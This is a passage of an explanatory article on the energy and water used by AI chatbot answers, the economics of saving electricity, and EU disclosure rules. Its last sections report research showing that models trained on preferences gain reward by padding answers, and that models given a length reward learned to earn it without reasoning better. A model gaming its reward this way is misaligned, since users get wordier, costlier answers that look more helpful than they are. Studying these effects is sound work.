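The US figure is 65 times Google's. A factor of about four comes from water per kilowatt-hour, because Li and colleagues count the water used at power plants, and a factor of about 17 comes from energy. Li and colleagues called their figure of 4 Wh conservative, citing a test in which a Llama model with 70 billion parameters used about 10 Wh per request. Later tests with large batches found far less. Caravaca and colleagues measured about 0.08 Wh of GPU energy for a 300-token answer from a similar Llama model. The 4 Wh figure may have been fair for GPT-3 on the hardware of its time, but it is too high for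 a short answer from an efficient service today.

In the blog post that gave 0.34 Wh for the average ChatGPT query, Altman put the query's water use at 0.000085 gallons (0.32 mL). He didn't state the model, the answer length or which water uses the figure includes. The two figures work out to 0.95 litres per kilowatt-hour. Power plants alone consume more than that on every grid Li and colleagues list, so Altman's figure almost certainly covers only cooling. Adding power-plant water at the US average brings it to about 1.4 mL.

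*Our contribution to a global environmental standard for AI* (Mistral AI, 2025) reports that a 400-token response from the company's assistant, Le Chat, uses 45 mL of water. The figure comes from a life-cycle analysis that counts the manufacture of the servers but not the user's device. Mistral AI calls the 45 mL a marginal impact, but it includes a share of the water used to make existing servers, which belongs in an average rather than a marginal figure. The company describes the study as a first approximation, partly because it had to estimate the impact of making GPUs.

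Manufacturing probably explains little of the gap with Google. TechSpot's *How much pollution does AI create?* reports that training and answering accounted for 91 per cent of the water consumed over the life of Mistral Large 2. If power plants consumed all 45 mL, the answer would have used about 4.5 Wh at the United Nations report's world average for water per kilowatt-hour, or 14 Wh at the US average. Both are far above the few tenths of a watt-hour that other studies found for a short chat. Mistral has not published the energy use, so outsiders cannot tell whether its service used more electricity or its analysis assigned more water to each kilowatt-hour.

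The United Nations report (Aczel et al.) estimates that generating one image takes 2.9 Wh of electricity and 29 mL of water. For text, it assumes 0.42 Wh per prompt and calculates that 2.5 billion ChatGPT prompts a day use 3.8 billion litres of water a year, or about 4 mL each. Both water figures cover only the water used to generate electricity. They leave out the water used to cool data centres, which is all that Google counts.

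The Indian newspaper Free Press Journal attributed the 29 mL to a standard text prompt and gave the total of 3.8 billion litres in the next sentence. At 29 mL each, 2.5 billion prompts a day would use 26 billion litres a year, seven times that total.

### The bottle of water per email

In September 2024 the Washington Post, working with Ren, reported that GPT-4 uses 519 mL of water to write a 100-word email. Fortune and many others repeated the figure, and readers took it to mean that every prompt uses a bottle of water inside a data centre. The calculation also counted water used by power plants, and its rate of 3.7 litres per kilowatt-hour was ordinary. The problem was the assumption that each email takes 140 Wh of energy. Masley points out that GPT-4's servers drew about 10 kW, so one email would have occupied a whole server for 50 seconds, though these servers handle many requests at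 once.

Masley also tried to reconstruct the 140 Wh figure. Ren had said on a podcast that he estimated GPT-4's energy by scaling up from smaller open models, using a rumoured size of 1.8 trillion parameters. Masley argues that this ignored the mixture-of-experts design described in the same rumours, which would use only about 280 billion parameters per token and cut the energy sixfold. He also criticised how the estimate scaled for length and argued that the underlying test was 4 to 20 times less efficient than a commercial service. Multiplying these corrections together, he estimates that the email used 0.5 to 2.6 Wh, or about 2 to 10 mL of water at 3.7 litres per kilowatt-hour.

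Ren, however, told Sentient's *Everyone's Talking About ChatGPT's Water Use* that the energy figure came from the mid-2024 version of EcoLogits, a project that estimates the footprint of AI services. He called the result "time-specific, assumption-based" and said it should not be used for ChatGPT in general or for today's systems. Masley's reconstruction is therefore an inference about the method. Its factor of 4 to 20 comes from Microsoft's comparison of only four earlier figures.

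His conclusion that the number was far too high doesn't depend on those details. Goedecke (2024) had reached a similar view within weeks in *Talking to ChatGPT costs 5ml of water, not 500ml*, and EcoLogits now gives about 6 mL for an email from a newer ChatGPT model. Ren attributes the change to new methods and newer data, and says it is broadly consistent with the 33-fold fall in energy that Google reported for Gemini. But the drop from 519 to 6 mL is 85-fold, and any part of it that comes from new methods corrects the old estimate rather than showing that less water is used.

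| Figure | Model and answer | Energy | Water included | Water per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elsworth and colleagues | Gemini, median text prompt, length unpublished | 0.24 Wh | Cooling | 0.26 mL |
| Altman | ChatGPT, "average" query, length unpublished | 0.34 Wh | Unstated, probably cooling | 0.32 mL |
| Aczel and colleagues | ChatGPT, text prompt, length unstated | 0.42 Wh | Power plants | About 4 mL |
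| Li and colleagues | GPT-3, 150 to 300 words | 4 Wh | Cooling and power plants | 7 to 48 mL |
| Mistral AI | Le Chat, 400 tokens | Unpublished | Cooling, power plants and manufacturing | 45 mL |
| Washington Post | GPT-4, 100 words | 140 Wh | Cooling and power plants | 519 mL |

Water per answer differs 2,000-fold between the top and bottom rows. Energy per answer differs almost 600-fold, and water per kilowatt-hour only about 3.5-fold.

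Another common error is to report water withdrawal as consumption. Li and colleagues projected that AI worldwide would withdraw 4.2 to 6.6 billion cubic metres in 2027 and consume 0.38 to 0.60 billion. In her book *Empire of AI*, the journalist Karen Hao wrote that AI could "consume" the amount projected for withdrawal. Hao (2025) corrected the word to "use" and added that the total includes water for generating electricity. The mistake persists in research papers such as *Beyond the Last Truffula Tree*, which gives 4.2 to 6.6 billion cubic metres as AI's "water footprint", a term that Li and colleagues reserve for consumption unless they specify otherwise.

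### Cooling, climate and season

On-site water use varies widely between places, which a fleet average doesn't show. In Microsoft's data, WUE was 1.63 litres per kilowatt-hour in Arizona, 0.25 in Texas and 0.02 in Ireland. In cool climates, operators can cool the building with outside air and evaporate water only when the temperature is above about 29°C or the air is too dry. Dry coolers, which work like a car radiator, consume no water on site in any season, but their fans and chillers generally need more electricity.

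Suppose, for illustration, that a site with cooling towers consumes 1 litre of water per kilowatt-hour of computing and has a PUE of 1.10, while the same site with dry coolers consumes no water and has a PUE of 1.25. Dry cooling then uses an extra 0.15 kWh of electricity per kilowatt-hour of computing. At the US average of 3.14 litres per kWh, power plants consume another 0.47 litres to generate it, so total water use falls by about half a litre. At Washington State's 9.5 litres per kWh, they consume another 1.43 litres and the total rises, although most of this extra water is reservoir evaporation. Dry cooling therefore usually saves water overall, but it raises electricity use by about 14 per cent in this example.

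Where the water comes from matters as well as how much is used. Dry cooling takes the load off the local supply and puts a smaller one on rivers near the power plants, which may be in another state. This helps a desert town even if total water use does not fall.

Cutting carbon can also increase water use. Solar power is most plentiful in the hot hours when cooling towers evaporate the most water. In a five-day sample from Virginia, Li and colleagues found almost no correlation between the carbon intensity and water intensity of the grid's electricity. Aczel and colleagues calculate that replacing coal with bioenergy cuts the carbon footprint of electricity by 72 per cent on average, but makes its water footprint more than 30 times as large.

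### What a town needs to know

Google based its 0.26 mL figure on the previous year's average WUE across its data centres, to smooth out differences between sites and seasons. Those differences matter to people who live near a data centre. A site whose computers draw 100 MW would consume about 2.8 million litres a day at Google's average WUE, 3.9 million at Microsoft's Arizona figure and 48,000 at its Irish one. Li and colleagues say evaporation can reach 9 litres per kilowatt-hour, depending on the weather and how operators run the site, which would mean 21.6 million litres a day. Evaporation is higher in hot weather, when a town's other users also need the most water.

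A litre of water matters more where water is scarce. *Beyond the Last Truffula Tree* reports that the American West and Southwest have about 20 per cent of the country's servers but around 70 per cent of the industry's water scarcity footprint, a measure that gives more weight to water from dry regions. In Middenmeer in the Netherlands, a Microsoft data centre used 84 million litres in the drought year of 2021, compared with earlier estimates of 12 to 20 million. That is a small amount nationally, but local farmers have opposed the site ever since.

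In *The AI water issue is fake*, Masley argues that AI uses too little water to justify a boycott or special national concern, but accepts that single data centres can strain local systems as other industries do. The evidence from Middenmeer is compatible with this view. A data centre can use a tiny amount of water per prompt and still cause a serious local shortage, because it may serve people all over the world.

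Comparisons with a town's water use are easy to get wrong. Hao's book said that a data centre Google had proposed in Cerrillos, Chile, could need more than a thousand times as much water as the residents. Masley questioned the figure, and Hao's correction explains that her Chilean collaborator found that a government document had labelled cubic metres as litres (see also WIRED, 2025). Hao now writes that the data centre could use more water than the population of about 88,000, because its permitted maximum of 169 litres a second comes to 5.33 billion litres a year, against 5.10 billion for the residents.

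Masley still considers that too high. *Empire of AI is wildly misleading about AI water use* puts the data centre at about 0.22 times the city's use, which implies that it would draw roughly a fifth of its permitted maximum. Hao kept the maximum because researchers do not agree on a discount and because companies can ask for more later. Amazon, for example, asked to raise the limit at three data centres in Aragon, Spain, by 48 per cent, citing climate change. The maximum is the right figure for deciding whether to grant a permit, and expected use for describing an ordinary year. Neither figure was measured, because the data centre was only a proposal.

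A comparison can mislead even when the volume is correct. Aczel and colleagues say that the 5.5 billion litres a year allowed to Google's data centre in Mesa, Arizona, could meet the basic needs of 753,000 people in Sub-Saharan Africa. That assumes 20 litres a person a day. At the 159 or so litres that residents of Cerrillos use, the same permit would supply about 95,000 people. A council in Mesa would do better to compare the permit with the town's own supply on its driest days.

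## What a saved watt-hour is worth to the provider

A million short answers at Microsoft's median of 0.31 Wh use 310 kWh, which costs about $25 at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour. Producing them also keeps a server with eight H100s busy for about 36 hours, which costs several hundred dollars in rent. A provider that can buy all the electricity it wants therefore gains much more from saving chip time than from saving electricity. But many operators in 2026 face limits on how much electricity they can buy, so a saved watt-hour is worth far more to them than its price.

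### Electricity's share of the cost

The server in Microsoft's calculation draws 7.14 kW in use, or 8.57 kW with a PUE of 1.2. At 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity costs $0.69 an hour. Renting eight chips at $2 an hour each costs $16 an hour, so electricity comes to about 4 per cent of the rent.

Both prices were higher in 2026. American industrial customers paid an average of 9.64 cents per kilowatt-hour in August and commercial customers paid 14.47, according to the US Energy Information Administration's *Electricity Monthly Update* (2026). The index described in SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* puts the rental price of an H100 at $2.82 an hour. One-year contracts are cheaper, at $2.35 in March 2026 according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026). Without a commitment, the cloud company Nebius charges $4.50 an hour for an H100 and $8.50 for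 a B200, according to its *AI Cloud pricing*. It also rents out spare H100s from $0.79 an hour, but can take them back.

| Chip and price per hour | Electricity price | Rent for eight chips | Electricity | Share of rent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100, $2.00 (illustration) | 8 cents | $16.00 | $0.69 | 4.3% |
| H100, one-year contract, $2.35 | 9.64 cents | $18.80 | $0.83 | 4.4% |
| H100, market index, $2.82 | 9.64 cents | $22.56 | $0.83 | 3.7% |
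| H100, market index, $2.82 | 14.47 cents | $22.56 | $1.24 | 5.5% |
| H100, Nebius on demand, $4.50 | 9.64 cents | $36.00 | $0.83 | 2.3% |
| B200, Nebius on demand, $8.50 | 9.64 cents | $68.00 | $1.18 | 1.7% |
| H100, Nebius spare capacity, $0.79 | 9.64 cents | $6.32 | $0.83 | 13% |

The B200 row scales up the server's power in proportion to the chip's higher maximum, 1,000 watts against 700. The last row shows the case where the electricity bill matters most, a chip that would otherwise sit idle. Its owner has already paid for it, so electricity is a large part of the cost of giving it low-priority work.

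When chips are scarce, rents rise and electricity becomes a smaller share of the total cost. One-year H100 contracts cost $1.70 an hour in October 2025, when electricity at 9.64 cents would have been about 6 per cent of the rent. By March 2026 rents had risen almost 40 per cent, and electricity's share had fallen to 4.4 per cent. Industrial electricity prices rose 7.3 per cent in the year to August 2026.

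Nebius charges by the hour and has no separate charge for electricity, so if a customer on those terms makes its chips draw less power, Nebius gets the saving.

Electricity is a larger share of an owner's costs, because rent also includes the owner's profit. Epoch AI models a data centre with 1 GW of computing equipment that belongs to a large American cloud company. It costs about $8.5 billion a year, including a yearly share of the cost of the chips and buildings. With a PUE of 1.14 and computers running at 71 per cent of capacity:

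1 GW × 1.14 × 0.71 × 8,760 hours = 7.1 TWh a year

At the 8.34 cents that Epoch AI assumes, this electricity costs about $590 million, or 7 per cent of the total. Epoch AI's total rises to about $13 billion if the computing equipment lasts three years and falls to $7 billion if it lasts seven, so electricity's share ranges from 4.5 to 8.4 per cent.

*AI Electricity use* (2026), a post on the academic group blog Crooked Timber, assumes a much larger share. It takes OpenAI's cost of revenue as about $8 billion and supposes that a quarter of it goes on electricity, which implies 20 TWh a year at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. On the same figures, Epoch AI's 7 per cent would imply 5.6 TWh. The lower share is more believable because Epoch AI built it up from the prices of servers, buildings and power.

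### Energy saved as a by-product

At the index price of $2.82, the 36 server-hours needed for a million answers rent for about $817, and the electricity costs about $30. Cutting the electricity by a tenth without making the server any faster would save $3, while finishing the work in a tenth less time would save about $82 in rent.

Most software improvements save both chip time and energy. Faster serving programs, smaller models and shorter answers all reduce the time a chip spends on each request, and therefore the energy it uses. This probably explains why Google's energy per median prompt fell so far in a year even though electricity is a minor cost. Engineers had a strong reason to make each chip answer more prompts, and doing so also saved energy.

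Savings that reduce only the electricity bill are easier to neglect. Vadari's driver setting, which stops idle chips from running at full clock speed, cuts about 50 watts from an H100. Even if the chip sat idle all year, this would save about $42 at the industrial electricity price, while renting the chip for the year would cost roughly $24,700. A company with 100,000 chips that are idle a tenth of the time would save about $420,000 a year. That would easily pay for an engineer to change the setting, but the engineer might earn the company more by speeding up the model.

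### When saving energy slows the answer

Some changes save energy at the expense of chip time or the user's wait. The table shows the usual direction of each effect.

| Change | Energy per answer | Chip time per answer | User's wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shorter answer | Falls | Falls | Falls |
| Larger batch, until the chip is full | Falls | Falls | Rises |
| More chips for the same batch | Rises | Rises | Falls |
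| Lower clock speed or power cap | Falls | Rises | Rises |
| Lower clock speed on idle chips only | Falls | Unchanged | Unchanged |

Larger batches save the provider electricity and chip time but make users wait longer. How large to make them is a commercial decision that depends on how much delay customers will accept. A voice assistant has to reply almost at once, while a company that wants 10,000 contracts summarised overnight can easily wait a few extra seconds.

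Spreading the same batch over more chips usually shortens the delay but raises the energy per token. In tests by Chung and colleagues, adding B200s without enlarging the batch raised the energy per token every time and shortened the delay in 81 per cent of cases. With H100s, energy rose in 93 per cent of cases and the delay always fell. The chips spend part of their time exchanging data, so doubling their number does not halve the delay. A provider that adds chips to speed up its answers therefore makes them less efficient, unless the extra memory allows a larger batch.

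A power cap limits the watts a chip may draw, and the chip slows its clock to stay within the limit. Chung and colleagues name power limits and clock speed as important settings but did not test them. In an invented example, a cap cuts a server's power by 20 per cent and its speed by 10 per cent. Each answer then takes 11 per cent more server time and uses 11 per cent less energy. If electricity is 7 per cent of the owner's costs and the other costs are proportional to server time, the cost per answer rises by almost 10 per cent.

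On the same assumptions, a 1 per cent slowdown saves the provider money only if it cuts energy per answer by more than 13 per cent. That is possible while a model writes, when memory limits its speed, but unlikely while it reads a prompt, when calculation does. An operator with plenty of electricity would therefore lower the chip's clock speed only during writing, if at all.

### When power is the limit

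The calculation changes if an operator has customers waiting and cannot get more electricity. Its output then depends on how many tokens each watt produces, and Chung and colleagues show that this is the inverse of energy per token:

tokens per second per watt = (tokens ÷ seconds) ÷ (joules ÷ seconds) = tokens ÷ joules

A server that uses 0.5 joules per token produces 2 tokens a second for every watt it draws. Cutting the energy to 0.4 joules per token raises that to 2.5, so a 20 per cent saving in energy allows 25 per cent more output from the same power.

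At Microsoft's 0.31 Wh per answer, a site limited to 10 MW, including cooling and other overhead, can run about 1,170 servers and produce 8,950 answers a second. Suppose new software makes the same servers faster at the same power, cutting the energy per answer by 20 per cent. The table compares a site with waiting customers to one that has none and switches off the servers it no longer needs. The value of the answers is based on the market rent of the chips that originally produced them, which is a cautious measure of what the answers earn.

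| | Before | After, customers waiting | After, no extra demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers per second | 8,950 | 11,190 | 8,950 |
| Power drawn | 10 MW | 10 MW | 8 MW |
| Electricity bill per hour | $964 | $964 | $771 |
| Value of answers per hour | $26,300 | $32,900 | $26,300 |

The site without extra demand saves $193 an hour on electricity, and it gains much more if it can also rent out the unused servers. The site with waiting customers earns about $6,600 an hour more, or roughly $3.30 for each kilowatt-hour saved, which is 34 times the price of the electricity. Its total electricity use stays the same because it uses the saved energy to sell more answers.

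This value assumes that the operator needs no more chips. If the saving comes from a power cap, the operator has to install more servers to use the freed electricity. In the invented example above, the cap lets the site run 25 per cent more servers, each at 90 per cent of its former speed, so output rises by 12.5 per cent. If servers make up four-fifths of the site's cost, total cost rises by 20 per cent. Each extra answer then costs 1.6 times the previous average, so the cap is profitable only if answers sell for more than that. It is much more likely to be profitable if the operator already owns the extra servers but lacks the power to run them.

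Amazon may be in that position. TechSpot's *"Dark GPUs" at Amazon show the limits of the AI buildout* (2026) describes reports that the company receives billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia racks a month although some sites lack the electricity for them. The internal documents behind the reports came from Business Insider. A Chinese article by 龙, *媒体爆料：连亚马逊云都“缺电”，数十亿英伟达芯片堆在仓库积灰*, puts deliveries at about $3 billion a month and describes some racks waiting in intermediate warehouses. At the rate Epoch AI uses to spread server costs over their lifetime, $3 billion of idle racks costs about $60 million a month. An Amazon spokesperson said the company routinely stores hardware near its sites until power is ready, and called this best practice.

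### How tight the limits are in 2026

Other evidence also suggests that power is scarce. *Data centre firms say the AI bottleneck is now power and labour* (Stan, 2026) reports that executives of NTT Data, Brookfield and Infosys said in October 2026 that electricity and skilled labour, more than chips, limited how fast companies could build data centres. New grid connections take about a decade in Amsterdam. Denmark's grid operator stopped accepting new ones in March, when projects in the queue totalled about 60 GW, compared with national peak demand of about 7 GW. The executives' firms sell or finance data centres and benefit when customers believe capacity is scarce, but the Danish queue is independent evidence.

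Existing sites can also lose power. The utility Entergy warned Amazon that it would have to start taking the company's Mississippi data centres off the grid at peak times, according to The Information's *How Amazon Rewired Its Data Centers After Mississippi Power Warning*. A provider could quickly sell any capacity it freed. DCD's *AWS capacity "largely" sold out in 2027, Amazon CEO claims* reports that Amazon's cloud business has also sold a good part of its 2028 capacity.

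Providers can also run short of chips or capital. SemiAnalysis reported in early 2026 that on-demand rentals of every type of chip had sold out, and that advanced wafers and memory were also scarce. Broadcom's chief executive said that capital might be the biggest constraint. An operator short of chips wants the most answers from each chip-hour, while one short of power wants the most from each kilowatt-hour. Faster software helps both, but a power cap helps only the operator short of power.

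The limits are also looser than they appear from the queues. *From Chips to Grids*, by the European think tank interface, finds that clusters shared by many customers typically use 30 to 40 per cent of their capacity and often leave contracted grid capacity unused. Grid limits apply to the highest draw at any moment, so saving energy at a busy hour can make room for another answer, while saving it at a quiet hour is usually worth only the price of the electricity. *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026) reports a proposal for data centres to shut down partly at peak times. Cutting their annual electricity use by 0.25 per cent in this way, equivalent to about 22 hours of full shutdown a year, could make room for another 76 GW on the American grid.

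Operators short of power can also pay to get more. Ostrovsky points out that companies willing to buy the chips can probably afford the power, and that xAI brought a 140 MW data centre online in 122 days by installing gas turbines. Tripling the price of electricity would add only about $1.65 an hour to the cost of an H100 server that rents for $22.56 an hour. The value of a saved kilowatt-hour should therefore stay high only until the operator can get more power, and then fall towards the cost of generating it on site. Getting more power could take a long time where a grid connection takes ten years and the authorities restrict gas turbines.

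### Reputation and disclosure rules

Public opposition gives companies another reason to care about energy, but it mostly concerns the total load. Stan reports that Scotland's governing party has voted to freeze new data centres. According to the party's resolution, 24 large projects would together draw more than 1.5 times the country's peak demand. Ministers have not decided whether to act on the resolution. Making each answer more efficient would do little to satisfy these critics if the operator used the freed capacity to generate more answers.

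A low figure per answer is still useful publicity, and Google and OpenAI have both published one. But OpenAI and Anthropic prepared to go public without publishing any emissions data, which suggests investors are not pressing hard for it.

Article 53 of the EU's AI Act creates a stronger duty by requiring companies that provide general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, to keep technical documentation that includes each model's energy consumption. Companies that do not know this figure can base it on the computing resources used, according to *Energy and resource efficiency*, a guide from the German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur.

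It is less clear how far this duty covers answers. *AI, Climate, and Regulation* (2024) found that the Act left out the energy used for inference, and proposed an interpretation that would include it. The transparency chapter of the EU's voluntary code of practice (European Commission, 2025) partly fills this gap. Its form has fields for the energy used in training and, for inference, the amount of computation needed for a benchmark task. The computation figure omits the effect of batch size and the energy used by idle machines and the building.

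The Green Software Foundation, an industry group, notes that the Act lets only the authorities see these numbers and sets no standard method for measuring them. A member of the European Parliament has complained that the code seems to exempt companies from the energy requirement in some circumstances. The European Ombudswoman then opened an inquiry and asked the Commission for a first meeting by 20 March 2026 (*Ombudswoman asks Commission for clarity on guidelines assisting AI Act implementation*).

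The Commission's AI Office has so far relied mainly on technical talks with companies for enforcement, and it expects these talks to intensify after August 2026, according to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*. The Bundesnetzagentur says the standards meant to set out the detailed energy requirements are not yet available.

The Commission is also looking for a better way to measure energy use. A consultation that closed in May 2026 covered inference as well as training and could lead to an energy and emissions label for AI, according to Digital Watch's *EU consultation closes on AI energy measurement*. But MLex's *AI model providers might face EU energy-efficiency labeling system* reports that the AI Act gives the Commission no legal basis for such a label.

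According to interface, the EU's monitoring of data centres covers PUE and total electricity use but not how intensively operators use their AI chips. This can reward waste, because PUE counts every kilowatt-hour that reaches a server as useful. A data centre full of idle servers can therefore have an excellent PUE.

Neither these EU measures nor California's SB 253, which covers company-wide emissions, requires a company to state the energy used per prompt. For now, the rules give providers a reason to keep records but little reason to make answers more efficient. A public label could change that if it rated models by the energy they need for a fixed set of tasks, because a rating by energy per token would favour padded answers.

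## Why training makes answers longer

Shorter answers use less of a provider's electricity and chip time, yet answers have grown longer. Much of the growth comes from two methods that companies use to turn a raw model into a useful assistant. In preference training, people compare pairs of answers, and the model learns to write the kind they choose. This tends to make answers longer than the user needs. In the other method, the model practises on problems whose answers a computer can check. This leads it to write out more working, some of which makes a correct answer more likely and some of which is wasted.

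### Training on human preferences

Engineers start with a model that merely continues text and train it on example answers until it imitates them. They then collect pairs of answers to the same prompt and record which one a rater preferred. From these pairs they train a reward model, a second model that scores answers. For two answers with scores R₁ and R₂, the standard formula puts the chance that a rater prefers the first at:

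e^R₁ ÷ (e^R₁ + e^R₂)

An answer that scores one point higher than another therefore has a 73 per cent chance of being preferred. Finally, the language model answers many prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and an algorithm such as proximal policy optimisation (PPO) makes high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty keeps the model close to its original version, to stop it from producing strange text that happens to score well.

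Each step of training on human preferences can favor longer answers. Raters may choose a longer answer because it contains more, or only because it looks more thorough. The reward model learns only from which answer the raters chose, and length is one of the easiest patterns to pick up. Once the score depends on length, the language model can raise its score by writing more, even if the extra text doesn't help the reader.

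Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) measured this in *A Long Way to Go*, using 7-billion-parameter Llama models and three public preference datasets. WebGPT contains human raters' choices between long answers to general questions. In Stack, upvotes on a technical forum determine which answer is better. In RLCD, a language model wrote both the better and the worse answer as instructed.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
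|---|---|---|---|
| How often the longer answer was the preferred one | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Correlation between reward score and length | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Average tokens before PPO | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Average tokens after PPO | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Share of the score gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate over the starting model, normal reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate over the starting model, length-only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |

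The WebGPT raters only slightly preferred longer answers, but training magnified that preference. The reward model's scores closely tracked length, and PPO then more than doubled the length of the answers. Singhal and colleagues found that the reward models learned little from most pairs of answers, and that their confident predictions, including the wrong ones, mostly picked the longer answer.

To measure how much of the improvement came from length alone, *A Long Way to Go* sorted answers into 20-token bands and compared scores within each band before and after PPO. Almost none of the gain remained on WebGPT. More remained on Stack, partly because its answers were already near the length limit and could not get much longer.

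They then replaced the reward model with a formula that ignored content and gave the highest score to any answer of a chosen length. The resulting models beat the starting model about as often as the normally trained ones did. On WebGPT, the length-only model's answers averaged 118 tokens and the normally trained model's averaged 230, but the longer answers did almost no better with the judges.

The judges responded to more than length, however. When Singhal and colleagues picked the longest of eight answers from the untrained WebGPT model, the chosen answers averaged 141 tokens and won only 48 per cent of the time. Training towards a target length evidently changed what the model wrote as well as how much. The judges were also simulated by prompting OpenAI models, and may have had a length bias.

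Later work has confirmed the bias but made it harder to interpret. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (Borisov, Gröger and colleagues, 2026) reviews much of this work. Direct preference optimisation, which trains on the pairs without a separate reward model, can also lengthen answers. Chiang and Lee (2024) asked questions whose answers were already in the prompt, and models trained on preferences still wrote out long calculations, often adding errors. As a judge, GPT-4 tended to choose long answers even when they were wrong and the short ones were right. Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that models also write more when they are uncertain, even if told to be concise.

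Hu and colleagues (2024) partly defend longer answers, arguing that they win mainly because they contain more information. That is a fair reason to prefer a long answer to an open question, but it does not explain why a judge would choose a long wrong answer. Nearly all of this evidence comes from open models and public preference data, so it is better evidence for the mechanism than for the size of the bias in any current commercial model.

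### Rankings that reward length

Some public rankings rely on the same kind of comparison. AlpacaEval, for example, uses GPT-4 to compare a model's answers with a reference model's and reports how often the model wins. If the judge favours long answers, a developer can raise a model's rank by making it wordier.

Dubois and colleagues (2024) responded with a length-controlled win rate. They fit a statistical model of the judge's choices that includes the difference in length, then calculate the win rate with that difference set to zero. In a simplified example, a language model wins 60 per cent of comparisons, or 0.41 in log-odds, the scale the statistical model uses. If its longer answers account for 0.30 of that, 0.11 remains and the corrected win rate is 53 per cent.

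The correction raised the ranking's agreement with Chatbot Arena, where the public votes on pairs of answers, from 0.94 to 0.98, according to *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026), a study by the data-selection company DatologyAI. Open models trained on preferences fell the most in the ranking. The Arena is an imperfect standard, because its voters may favour length as the WebGPT raters did. If Hu and colleagues are right, the correction also removes some credit for useful information. They instead match the reference answer's length to that of the answer under test, which avoids assuming that length has a fixed effect.

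### Practice on checkable problems

A program can check a piece of code or the answer to a mathematics problem, so training on these tasks needs no human rater. The model writes out its working and a final answer, and receives a reward if the answer is correct. Over many attempts, training makes the kinds of working that lead to correct answers more common.

Models often do better when they work through a problem at greater length. Every extra token gives the model another round of computation before it answers. It can use these tokens to split a problem into steps, check a result, or abandon a bad approach and try another. Attempts that include such checks succeed more often on hard problems, so training reinforces them even if nobody asks for longer answers.

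Epoch AI published token counts that show how much this can buy. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, can answer with or without reasoning:

| Test | Tokens without reasoning | Correct | Tokens with reasoning | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 591 | 66% | 13,013 | 77% |
| Hard competition mathematics (MATH level 5) | 823 | 68% | 13,667 | 91% |
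| Harder competition mathematics (mock AIME) | 1,436 | 22% | 26,990 | 58% |

Reasoning used 17 to 22 times as many tokens as answering without it. It more than doubled the share of correct answers on the mock AIME and raised it by 11 percentage points on the science questions, two-thirds of which needed no reasoning.

Part of the growth may have nothing to do with better answers. Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues (2025), in *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning*, argue that PPO itself favours long outputs when the model keeps failing. PPO assigns each token a share of the credit or blame for the final result, and with the usual settings most of it falls on the last tokens. The total blame for a wrong answer is therefore roughly fixed. But the algorithm averages over all the tokens in the answer, so more tokens dilute it:

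average loss ≈ −R ÷ (T × (1 − λ))

Here T is the number of tokens, R is the reward minus the algorithm's forecast of it, and λ, usually 0.95, controls how far back the credit reaches. If R is −0.5, a wrong answer of 1,000 tokens has a loss of 0.01 and one of 10,000 tokens has a loss of 0.001. Training adjusts the model to reduce the loss, so it favors the longer wrong answer. If R is +0.5, a correct answer of 1,000 tokens has a loss of −0.01 and one of 500 tokens has a loss of −0.02, so training favors the shorter one.

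Fatemi and colleagues tested this by training a model with 1.5 billion parameters on four olympiad problems that it never solved, so every attempt scored −0.5. Its answers grew longer as the loss fell, but no more correct.

The formula compares the loss on whole answers, but training changes the probability of each next token, so the formula alone is only suggestive. The argument for GRPO, a related algorithm, is more direct. When an answer scores below its group's average, the update makes its tokens less likely, including the one that ends the answer, so the model becomes less likely to stop at that point.

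If this is right, training on problems that are far too hard for the model makes its answers longer, while training on problems it can sometimes solve makes them shorter. Fatemi and colleagues therefore propose a second round of training on problems the model solves at least occasionally, and report much shorter reasoning with the same or better accuracy.

Correct answers are usually shorter than wrong ones. A DeepSeek-derived model with 7 billion parameters averaged 3,204 tokens on the mathematics problems it got right and 10,436 on those it got wrong. This is only weak evidence that brevity improves accuracy, because hard problems cause both long answers and mistakes.

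The evidence of waste is better within a single chain of reasoning. *Know When to Stop* (2026) reports that some models reach the correct answer, confirm it several times, then switch to a wrong one. Rewarding every confirmation equally would encourage this repetition, so the paper proposes a training method that gives full credit for first reaching the answer and less for each repeat.

Rewarding length directly also causes problems. In *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (2025), models trained for long enough learned to earn a length reward without reasoning better, and the researchers had to add a penalty for repetition.

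### How long answers have become

Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the average output on its benchmark questions was growing about 2.2-fold a year for ordinary models and 5-fold for reasoning models. Reasoning models wrote about eight times as many tokens as ordinary ones. The data include the June 2023 version of GPT-4, which averaged 216 tokens on the graduate-level science questions. GPT-4.1 averaged 797 in April 2025 and answered 67 per cent correctly, compared with 31 per cent for GPT-4.

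These growth rates come from science and mathematics questions, where writing out the steps helps, so they do not carry over to everyday chat. The data also end in spring 2025, and reasoning has since become more concise. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* compares two OpenAI models that each solved about 27 per cent of the very hard mathematics problems in FrontierMath. The first, o4-mini, needed about 43 million output tokens in April 2025, while GPT-5.2 on a low reasoning setting needed about 5 million in December, roughly a ninth as many. Anthropic also made Claude's reasoning much more concise after Sonnet 3.7.

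Average output may still have risen, because a model that needs fewer tokens for one problem can use more on a harder one. Token use also varies widely between models at any one time. Nous Research's *Measuring Thinking Efficiency in Reasoning Models* found in 2025 that open models used 1.5 to 4 times as many tokens as closed ones, and up to 10 times as many on simple knowledge questions.

For everyday requests, the best evidence comes from YapBench, Borisov and colleagues' benchmark of unnecessary text. It has 304 English prompts of three types that need only a very short answer: empty or unclear messages, factual questions, and requests for a single line of code. For each prompt, the researchers wrote the shortest answer that was still correct and clear. A model's score on a prompt is the number of characters it wrote beyond the length of that answer, or zero if it wrote no more. Its overall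 score is the average of its median scores on the three types.

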